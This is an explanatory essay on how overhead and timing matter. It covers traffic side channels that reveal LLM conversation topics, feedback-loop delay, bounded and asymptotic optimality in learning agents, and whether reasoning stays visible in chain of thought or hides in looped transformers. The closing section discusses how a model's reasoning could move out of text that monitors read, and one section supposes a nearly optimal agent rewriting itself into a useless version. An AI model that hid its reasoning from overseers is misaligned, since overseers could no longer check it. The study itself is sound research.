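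McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this is enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and arrival times alone. Their measure combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It is 100% for a perfect classifier and, by their account, about 50% for random guessing. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

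Sizes usually revealed more than times. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while times alone gave at most 64%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, times gave the higher score, 83% compared with 79% for sizes. Hiding only sizes or only times therefore protects some models much better than others.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For the same number of models, 17, they calculated that an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of these conversations without a false alarm. This projection is fragile. For four of the models, the share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would produce that drop, so the test was too small to measure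 the false-alarm rates that matter when the topic is this rare. The experiment clearly shows that the topic leaks, but it provides much less evidence about whether a government could pick out individual speakers from a whole country's traffic.

The defences they tried gave only partial protection. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, adding random text to each piece reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake packets had a similar effect and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. For most of the other models they tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft have added random padding to their streamed replies, which hides packet sizes but not timing.

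Traffic can reveal more than the topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten openly available models. From encrypted traffic alone, their classifiers identified which model was answering with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of request the user had made with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. When teams of AI agents worked on a shared task, the classifiers identified which of ten kinds of task it was with up to 90.7% accuracy. In all tests, the eavesdropper knew the possible answers in advance and had examples of each, which made the problem easier than it would be on an open network.

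Some leaks come from techniques that make a model faster without changing its answers. In speculative decoding, a cheap method drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together and keeps the ones it accepts. The standard version produces text with exactly the same probabilities as the large model alone, but predictable passages arrive faster than surprising ones. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) shows that an eavesdropper can use this pattern to identify which of 50 known questions a user asked. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), accuracy across four versions of the technique ranged from 78% to 100% when the model's replies varied little, and from 24% to nearly 100% when they varied more. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

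Caching creates another leak. A service can store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for other prompts that begin the same way, so the first token arrives sooner. If customers share the stored work, a fast reply can reveal to one customer that another recently sent the same text. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that holds back the first token until a target time. Suppose a reply normally starts after 800 milliseconds but after only 200 with stored work, and the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds. If the service just holds the fast reply for 600 milliseconds, about 30 finished tokens pile up and arrive in a burst, which reveals the delay. *Mirage* therefore delays every token by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between them. It also limits the longest waits to traffic that looks like an attack, because ordinary users would otherwise lose much of the speed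 gained from caching.

### How much delay a feedback loop tolerates

Holding back an answer is a minor inconvenience to someone reading text, but it can have much worse effects on a machine that uses each answer to correct its own movement. Suppose a room is 8 degrees too warm, and every minute a controller removes half of the error it has measured. With fresh measurements, the error falls from 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1. If the measurements are three minutes old, the controller keeps cooling the room after it has reached the right temperature. Although the controller applies its rule correctly to every measurement it receives, the error swings to −10 degrees, then to +12, then to about −14, and keeps growing.

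Engineers can calculate how much delay such a loop tolerates. When an error oscillates, the controller's corrections oscillate too. At the crossover frequency, the corrections are as large as the errors. If they also lag enough to reinforce the errors instead of opposing them, the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take at this frequency before that happens. It is measured as an angle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees, or 2π radians.

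A delay of τ seconds shifts a wave with a frequency of ω radians per second by ωτ radians. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore subtract the crossover frequency times the delay from the phase margin. For a loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees (π/3 radians) and a single crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, this gives:

remaining margin = π/3 − 10τ

π/3 − 10τ > 0 when τ < π/30 ≈ 0.105 seconds

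If a computer takes 20 milliseconds to calculate each correction, the delay uses up 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and the loop remains stable. If another program computes the same control law but takes 200 milliseconds, a constant factor of ten longer, the delay uses up 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, and the oscillations grow until something reaches its limit or breaks.

A margin stated only as an angle doesn't show how much delay is safe. B. Wayne Bequette's textbook *Process Control* recommends at least 60 degrees, which the loop above satisfies. A loop with the same 60-degree margin and a crossover frequency of 100 radians per second would tolerate only about 10 milliseconds of delay, and even the fast program would make it unstable.

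An engineer can often make the slow program safe by using gentler corrections, which lowers the crossover frequency. If the phase margin without the delay stays at 60 degrees, the 200-millisecond program is barely stable at a crossover of 5 radians per second. To keep as much margin as the 20-millisecond program had, the engineer would have to lower the crossover to 1 radian per second, and the machine would then take about ten times as long to recover from a disturbance. The retuned controller would also no longer compute the same control law.

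Some machines fall over without quick corrections, like a broomstick balanced on a fingertip, and for them gentler corrections don't solve the problem of delay. Most feedback loops fail if the delay is large enough. For certain unstable systems, Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that no linear time-invariant controller, a standard type, can tolerate a delay above a fixed limit. If a program's overhead pushes the delay past that limit, a better control law of the same type can't compensate.

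People in a feedback loop face the same problem. In 1977, the Space Shuttle Enterprise began to oscillate as it came in to land on its fifth free flight, because the pilot's corrections were adding to the motion. The oscillations stopped when the pilot let go of the hand controller. Riley and Miller (1980), in *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays*, put two astronauts, two research pilots and an engineer in a moving simulator and added delays of up to 625 milliseconds between the hand controller and the simulated Shuttle. With small delays, the participants noticed the lag but had no such oscillations. The oscillations began at about 250 milliseconds, roughly the delay NASA estimated for the real flight, and generally became more frequent with longer delays.

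Delay was only one cause of the 1977 incident. Investigators blamed the roll oscillations mainly on software that blocked the pilot's roll commands for nearly 800 milliseconds while the control surfaces were already moving at full speed. The simulator left out this fault, so it isolates the effect of a steady delay. The tolerable delay also depended on the person and the workload, so a delay that is safe for an attentive operator can be unsafe for a busy one. The engineer, who used short pulses on the controller instead of continuous movements, still tracked the target accurately at 250 milliseconds, when the others' accuracy had begun to fall. When three of the participants also had to keep an audio tone steady, oscillations tended to become more frequent or to start at shorter delays.

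### Bounded optimality

Feedback loops become less stable as answers arrive later. In other tasks, an answer keeps its full value until a deadline and is worthless afterwards. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a theory of such tasks. Russell and Subramanian objected that AI researchers had aimed for programs that find the right action, however late. Such a chess program will choose the best move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

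Their theory treats timing as part of behaviour. An agent function specifies what an agent does at each moment, given what it has observed so far, and "nothing yet" counts as an action. A fast program and a slow one that reach the same conclusions therefore have different agent functions. An agent function is feasible on a machine M if some program running on M produces each action at the right moment. This is much stricter than computability, which requires only that some program eventually produces the right output.

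Let V(l, M, E) be the value of the results when machine M runs program l in environment E. If there are several possible environments, V is the average value across them, weighted by their probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal for M and E if no other program that M can run has a higher V. The definition compares only programs that M can run, so it never requires more than the machine can do. If M has a finite number of possible programs, at least one is bounded-optimal.

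Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sorts the letter into a bin. It must sort or reject each letter before the next one arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. It can choose among several neural networks, of which the slower ones are more accurate. If letters arrived at fixed intervals, the best program would run the most accurate network that finishes within the interval. With random arrivals, it is usually better to run a quick network first and slower ones afterwards, and to use the best result available when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with six letters a minute, the best such sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

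### A program that is optimal on a faster machine

Bounded-optimal programs are hard to find in general, and the best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly slower one. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker property. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. A program l has asymptotic bounded optimality if there are constants k and n₀ such that

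V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every program l′ and every n > n₀, where kM is the machine M made k times faster. In other words, in complex enough environments the program does at least as well as its best rival, provided that it gets a machine k times as fast as the rival's. An average-case version of the definition compares expected values instead of the lowest ones.

A program can meet the definition and still miss every deadline on the original machine. Suppose a new letter arrives every 8 seconds, and the best program takes 7 seconds per letter and sorts 70% of letters correctly. With three idle steps added after each of its steps, the program takes 28 seconds and never sorts a letter in time. On a machine four times as fast, the slowed program takes 7 seconds and again sorts 70% correctly, so it meets the definition with k = 4.

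The paper uses this weaker property to construct a universal program that works without knowing the deadline in advance. It runs a program suited to a deadline of 1 time unit, then one suited to 2 units, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best result so far. Suppose a rival finishes at time t. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and the programs up to and including that one take less than twice that deadline in total, which is less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them by time t. If the component programs need faster machines to match their rivals, the required speedup becomes four times the largest speedup any of them needs.

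The paper illustrates this with a machine that can run three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and earns an expected reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. An optimal program runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. The universal program runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. It repeats the 2-second procedure because that is the best choice for deadlines of both 2 and 4 seconds.

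| | Best program on M | Universal program on M | Universal program on 4M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.2 available after | 2 s | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| Reward of at least 0.5 available after | 7 s | 11 s | 2.75 s |
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

On the original machine, the universal program's best procedure finishes after 11 seconds, so it misses every possible deadline. If success required a reward of at least 0.5, the universal program would never succeed. On the faster machine, it does much better than its rival does on the slower one, but slightly worse than a program designed for the faster machine, which would earn about 0.58.

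Russell and Subramanian accept the factor k for the same reason that complexity theorists accept constants. Ignoring it lets researchers build on earlier results, combine programs into larger ones and prove theorems that don't depend on one particular machine. They consider a program that only needs a faster machine to be basically along the right lines, and would be happy with one "unless k were enormous". This is sensible when designing a system, because the designer can still buy faster hardware, but it gives no assurance about a system already in operation. If the 20-millisecond controller is the best possible program for its computer, the 200-millisecond one has asymptotic bounded optimality with k = 10, but the machine it controls still becomes unstable.

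The benefit of faster hardware also depends on whether it runs each step faster or runs more steps at once. A machine four times as fast completes each serial step in a quarter of the time, which four ordinary processors running in parallel can't do. They could still help the universal program, because it could start its procedures together instead of one after another, and the 7-second procedure would then finish after 7 seconds instead of 11. They wouldn't help the program with the idle steps, because each of its steps has to wait for the one before.

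The paper notes that one could also keep the same machine and slow down the whole environment by a factor of k, but dismisses this as less realistic. Operators can sometimes do it, though. If a mail facility feeds in letters at a quarter of the rate, the universal program will sort each letter at least as well as the best program does at full speed, but the facility will process only a quarter as many letters an hour. Operators can't slow the environment down when a falling object or an attacker sets the deadline.

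## Learning agents that match only in the long run

Russell and Subramanian's theory compares programs by how well they act within a deadline. A learning agent must also learn about its environment by acting in it, and it makes mistakes as it learns. Many general theorems about such agents describe only how well they act as time goes to infinity. Two learners can therefore satisfy the same theorem even if one makes far more mistakes than the other.

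Suppose two learners end up following the same policy (a rule for choosing actions), one after 3 errors and the other after 300. If each error has an independent 1% chance of destroying the learner, the first survives with probability 0.99³, or about 97%, and the second with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The error counts differ only by a constant factor of 100. An engineer who tested only the survivors would see them behave identically. For the second learner to be as safe as the first, each of its errors would need to have only about a 0.01% chance of destroying it.

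### Regret and asymptotic optimality

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, here between 0 and 1. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, a reward counts 1% less for each step of delay. The value of a policy at a given moment is the weighted average of the rewards expected from then on.

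An agent's regret after m steps is the highest expected total reward that any policy could have earned in those steps, minus the agent's own expected total. If the best policy earns 1 at every step and the agent earns 0 on 300 steps and 1 on the rest, the agent's regret is 300. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by m approaches zero as m grows.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two kinds of asymptotic optimality. Let V\*(t) be the best value available from the agent's situation at step t, and V(t) the value of the agent's own policy there. For every environment in a given class, the definitions require:

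- strong: V\*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞
- weak: the average of V\*(t) − V(t) over the first n steps → 0 as n → ∞

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016) gives an example of an agent that is weakly but not strongly optimal. One button always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the agent presses the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It is weakly optimal because its mistakes become increasingly rare, with only 20 in the first million steps. It isn't strongly optimal because the mistakes never stop, and at each one its value is at least 1 − γ below the best possible.

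Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discounting is computable, no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. Now consider a second environment with the same rewards, except that after that time a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and misses the better option in the second.

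An agent that makes random choices can avoid this. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, exploration becomes rarer but never stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces a randomised agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead over time, though no computer could run it exactly.

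Neither definition limits how long an agent may take to converge. With a fixed discount factor, an agent that chose at random for a trillion steps and then started Inq afresh would still be strongly optimal.

### Traps and recovery

A trap is a state, or group of states, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose a cleaning robot falls down the stairs at step 10, breaks, and gets no reward from then on. The best policy for a broken robot also gets no reward, so V\*(t) − V(t) is zero and the robot counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point out this consequence of their definitions and consider it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

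Regret does reflect the fall. If a working robot could earn 1/2 at every step, the broken robot's regret is about 500,000 after a million steps and keeps growing in proportion to time.

Leike and colleagues therefore add a condition called recoverability. It compares the best value still available after t − 1 steps of the best policy with the best value still available after t − 1 steps of any other policy, however bad:

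sup over π of | E\_best[V\*(t)] − E\_π[V\*(t)] | → 0 as t → ∞

The staircase violates this condition because the best available value stays at zero after a fall. In a recoverable environment, every agent whose expected shortfall V\*(t) − V(t) approaches zero has sublinear regret. The theorem also requires positive discount weights that never increase, and a horizon (how far ahead the agent effectively looks) that grows more slowly than t.

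Recoverability is a stricter condition than it may seem. Suppose a bad policy can always leave the agent ten unrewarded steps away from a source of steady reward. With a fixed γ of 0.9, those ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, however long the agent has been running, so the environment isn't recoverable. It becomes recoverable if the agent's horizon keeps growing, because ten steps then carry a shrinking share of the weight.

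Sublinear regret is itself only a long-run property. A regret bound of 10⁹·√m over m steps is sublinear, but an agent can't lose more than 1 per step, so the bound rules nothing out until m exceeds 10¹⁸. At one step per second, that would take about 32 billion years.

### Exploration in a dangerous world

An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every environment has to explore, and in a world with traps this exploration can destroy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020).

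Suppose an agent running a chemical plant has pressed a red button five times, always with bad results. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth press. An agent that never pressed the button again would not be optimal in that environment, so a strongly optimal agent has to press it a sixth time. The same argument applies to a seventh press and every later one.

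The argument assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent already getting such reward would have no reason to look for more. Under this assumption, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

Some of those plans may be fatal. If each attempt at one destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 10,000 attempts, this bound is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as n grows. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated. For weakly optimal agents, they prove the same about opportunities that recur regularly.

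"Incapacitated" covers some agents that nobody would call disabled, such as a chess program, which can't destroy itself by playing chess. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a great deal of ability before it became unable to destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person the means to do so. An asymptotically optimal agent might also run for a thousand years before it tried anything fatal, so the theorem doesn't predict an accident in any particular machine. It does show that a designer who wants the agent to survive shouldn't require asymptotic optimality.

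An agent that weighs the reward it gives up by exploring can reasonably stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 at first and may start to give 1 at some unknown step, but there is a 50% chance that it never will. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with action 0, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the reward it could get from then on. This loss results from the agent's caution and depends on the probabilities it started with.

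### The choice of universal machine

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction assigns these starting probabilities, or priors, by the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the universal machine that runs the program, which plays the same role as the choice of programming language. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c, the length of a translator that lets V run U's programs, such that for every x

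K\_V(x) ≤ K\_U(x) + c.

A Solomonoff-style prior gives a hypothesis of length K bits a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so adding c bits to its length divides its weight by 2ᶜ. In Levin's search, adding c bits to a program divides its share of the running time by the same factor.

With enough data, a predictor can overcome even a very large factor between the starting weights of two hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight than a rival, and predicts every bit with certainty while the rival gives each bit a 50% chance. Each observed bit then doubles the true hypothesis's weight relative to the rival's, so the two are equal after 100 bits. More generally, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of K(x), so changing the machine raises this limit only by a constant. That constant can still matter, because if each error has a 1% chance of being fatal, 100 extra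 errors reduce the chance of survival by a factor of almost three.

No such theorem holds for agents that act. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of universal machine for defining this prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, however foolish, arbitrarily closely.

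The proof uses a "dogmatic prior". It starts with a policy, such as "do nothing", and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both make the same predictions, so no observation can shift their relative weights of 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from deviating, and it follows the policy whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it remains 99% sure that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, and it never tests this belief.

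The machine that produces this prior can be close to the original one by the usual measure, the length of the programs needed to translate between them. For ε = 0.01, it can run the original machine's programs with seven extra bits, which lowers their weight by a factor of 128. Translating in the other direction requires a program that describes the policy and ε, and this program is short if the policy is simple.

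A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

Leike and Hutter note that the problem affects Bayesian learners more generally, not just AIXI, which is incomputable and so can't be run, if designers may weight the prior as they like. The problem disappears if the agent maximizes only its next reward, since permanent punishment then has almost no weight. A natural universal machine would also help, but attempts to define one have failed. Requiring a short translator to some reference machine doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose the reference machine.

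Another remedy is to add exploration, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. But exploration brings back the danger of traps, because an agent that explores enough to be optimal in every environment eventually tries things that can destroy it. If it explores too little, though, it may never correct a bad prior.

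### Nearly optimal agents that modify themselves

An agent can also get worse after a good start if it can rewrite itself. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that this ability doesn't harm a perfectly rational agent that judges each change by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this isn't true of agents that are only nearly optimal.

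They measure an agent by its total discounted reward, which can be at most 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent starts within ε of the best possible total. A loss of δ that begins at step t reduces the total, as judged at the start, by only γᵗ⁻¹·δ. The agent's expected loss from step t onwards, as judged at step t, can therefore be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

and some agents come within a factor of γ of this limit.

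With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, an agent that can modify itself starts within 0.01 of the maximum value of 100. Its possible loss doubles about every 69 steps and reaches 100 at step 918. The agent could act perfectly for 917 steps and then replace itself with a version that never earns anything again, and this plan would be within 0.01 of the best when measured at the start. Making ε a thousand times smaller delays the possible collapse only to step 1,605. An agent that can't modify itself and stays within ε of the best at every step never loses more than ε.

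Errors from imperfect knowledge don't compound in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but misjudges the reward of each step by up to ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any step onwards, which is 2 out of 100 in the same example. The agent won't adopt a change that looks worse by its own slightly mistaken standards.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that many nearly optimal agents would do better. They also assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that no human corrects it. The loss is small if people really care less about later steps at the rate γ, but serious if designers used discounting only to make the calculations manageable and care as much about step 918 as about step 1.

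### Priors, mentors and finite-time guarantees

The exploration theorem covers only agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so a designer can avoid it by using a narrower prior. One option is a prior that excludes traps, which is a common assumption in reinforcement learning. But the traps still exist in the world, and an agent that believes every mistake is reversible may explore recklessly. The assumption is safe only if someone has made sure the agent's environment has no traps. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting a child explore where it might break an arm but not its neck.

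A designer could instead exclude environments where dangerous-looking actions lead to great rewards. The agent would then have no reason to keep pressing the red button. But a prior that is too pessimistic about untried actions resembles the dogmatic prior, so the designer needs to know which actions are actually dangerous.

A mentor can supply some of that knowledge. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control approaches zero. Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

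Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Inq and two weakly optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than all three and better than its mentor, and it handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

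Mentee's guarantee still concerns only the long run, and it doesn't cover mistakes Mentee makes when acting on its own beliefs. A stronger result by Kosoy puts a finite bound on total regret when there are finitely many states, the agent can fully observe them, and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. This approach doesn't work where the same state may never recur.

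Guarantees for finite time are the most direct reply, because they limit the number of errors. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reports several for Markov decision processes, environments in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, one algorithm is more than ε below the best value on at most about

T/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ)

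steps, where T is the number of possible transitions between states and the formula omits constants and smaller factors. If these steps are the only dangerous ones, a designer can calculate a chance of survival from this number, which a statement about the limit doesn't allow.

The worst-case number of errors can be too large to be reassuring. For T = 1,000, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 300 billion. For the agent to survive that many errors with 97% probability, each one could have at most about a one in ten trillion chance of killing it. A real learner may make far fewer errors, but the designer would have to count them in tests where errors aren't fatal. For general computable environments, Leike and colleagues think finite-time guarantees are probably impossible without further assumptions.

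## Visible and hidden reasoning: measuring the serial depth of architectures

Learning agents that match in the long run can differ in how many errors they make before then. Similarly, two language models can solve the same problems with limited overhead but differ in how much of their reasoning people can read. One model may write its intermediate steps as a chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. Another may be a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times before it emits a token and keeps the intermediate results in its activations.

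### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. To produce a token, a transformer goes through four steps:

1. It converts each token of the text so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. It passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately.
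3. From the last token's final vector, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again at the first layer.

Attention can reuse vectors from earlier tokens, but each layer reads only what the layer below produced. Information therefore moves from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token the model has just picked.

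Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the result of the previous one, and each layer of a 60-layer model can perform one step. A single pass completes at most 60 steps, so the model needs 17 passes, and the 16 tokens it writes between them have to carry the intermediate results.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. They add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn to write from human language. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training. A model may also write out reasoning it could do in a single forward pass, but the architecture doesn't force it to keep doing so.

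The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else being equal, until other methods give similar insight into a model's reasoning.

### The same problems, with or without a record

Theorists describe a single pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates through which signals only move forward. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that any signal passes through. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates such as AND, OR and majority. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

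Some simple tasks are probably outside this class. Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times, and the model has to give their final order. If a standard conjecture is right, no fixed stack of layers can do this for every n. A model that writes down the order after each rearrangement can do it in n written steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove general bounds. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine solves in on the order of t steps, and CoT(t) those that a transformer solves with t tokens of reasoning. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

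TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". For the first part, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording what the machine wrote and how its heads moved. Attention then finds the last symbol written at the current position on the tape. The second part has a square because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones.

Transformers with polynomially many tokens of reasoning can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model that many times is probably intractable in practice.

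*To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of a chain of thought with T iterations, so it can also solve every problem in P with polynomially many iterations. It can't solve problems outside P with that many, because an ordinary computer can simulate each iteration of a fixed model in polynomial time.

Each design can therefore simulate the other with polynomial overhead, so the first two premises of the interchangeability argument hold in both directions. The third premise fails if safety depends on somebody reading the intermediate steps. The theorems are about which answers each design can compute, and they hold whether or not anyone can read the text.

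*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a range of designs between the two. Its transformer performs L steps of a simulated machine inside each token, which reduces both the number of tokens and the context length it needs by a factor of L. To simulate 10,000 machine steps with L = 1, the model writes 10,000 tokens, each recording one step. With L = 100, it performs the same steps in the same order but writes only 100 tokens, so a reader sees only every hundredth state.

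This result is about what transformers can express. The tokens in the construction are symbols for machine states, and the proof assumes that the right values are already in the model's memory. Zhou and Lu conjecture that such computations would be hard to learn when L is large, because training to predict the next token doesn't correct the steps inside the loop.

Transformers can solve more problems with a longer written chain of thought, even when the shorter and longer chains are both polynomial in length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) steps solve some problems that those with r(n) steps can't. Translating transformers into Turing machines and back would separate only t steps from t⁹, because each translation adds polynomial overhead. The proof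 pads inputs with filler symbols to get the finer result. If a developer shortens a model's reasoning from n^1.01 steps to n, the model loses the ability to solve some problems unless the computation moves outside the written chain.

### Ten loops and ten tokens

The two designs stop matching when the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input size.

| Steps for an input of size n | Written as chain of thought | Looped internally |
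|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Within TC⁰ | Within TC⁰ |
| About log n | Within TC⁰ | Can solve some problems believed to be outside TC⁰ |
| Polynomial in n | P | P |

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points by looping about log n times. Before the loop starts, the transformer records which pairs of points have a direct link. In each round, it records a path from i to j if it has already found paths from i to some point k and from k to j. The longest path it can detect doubles every round, so ten rounds cover all paths among 1,024 points.

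A written chain of the same length adds much less power in theory. If the vocabulary had two symbols, ten tokens could form only 1,024 chains, and a shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel to find the one the model would have written. The same argument works for any fixed vocabulary, because the number of chains of about log n tokens is polynomial in n. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten tokens can form 10⁵⁰ chains. No physical circuit could check them all, so the theorem doesn't show that ten written tokens are useless to a real model.

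Loops save steps because they can do independent parts of a calculation at the same time. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) show that a chain of thought can work through a calculation using one step per operation, while a loop needs only as many iterations as the calculation's depth. To combine 1,024 rearrangements of the cups, a chain of thought can apply them one by one. A loop can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then keep pairing the results until one remains, which takes ten rounds.

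Loops are better at some tasks, but Xu and Sato also prove that the randomness in picking tokens lets a chain of thought estimate some quantities, such as the number of solutions to a problem, that a deterministic loop probably can't.

A loop keeps depth low by using more of other resources. For a network of n points, the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers in total, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and n³ filler tokens as workspace. They point out that 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But 128 points already require about 2.1 million filler tokens, and 2.1 billion points would require about 10²⁸, so memory would limit the size of the network long before depth did.

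Extra workspace can't replace depth either. A transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even with polynomially many filler tokens, according to the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026).

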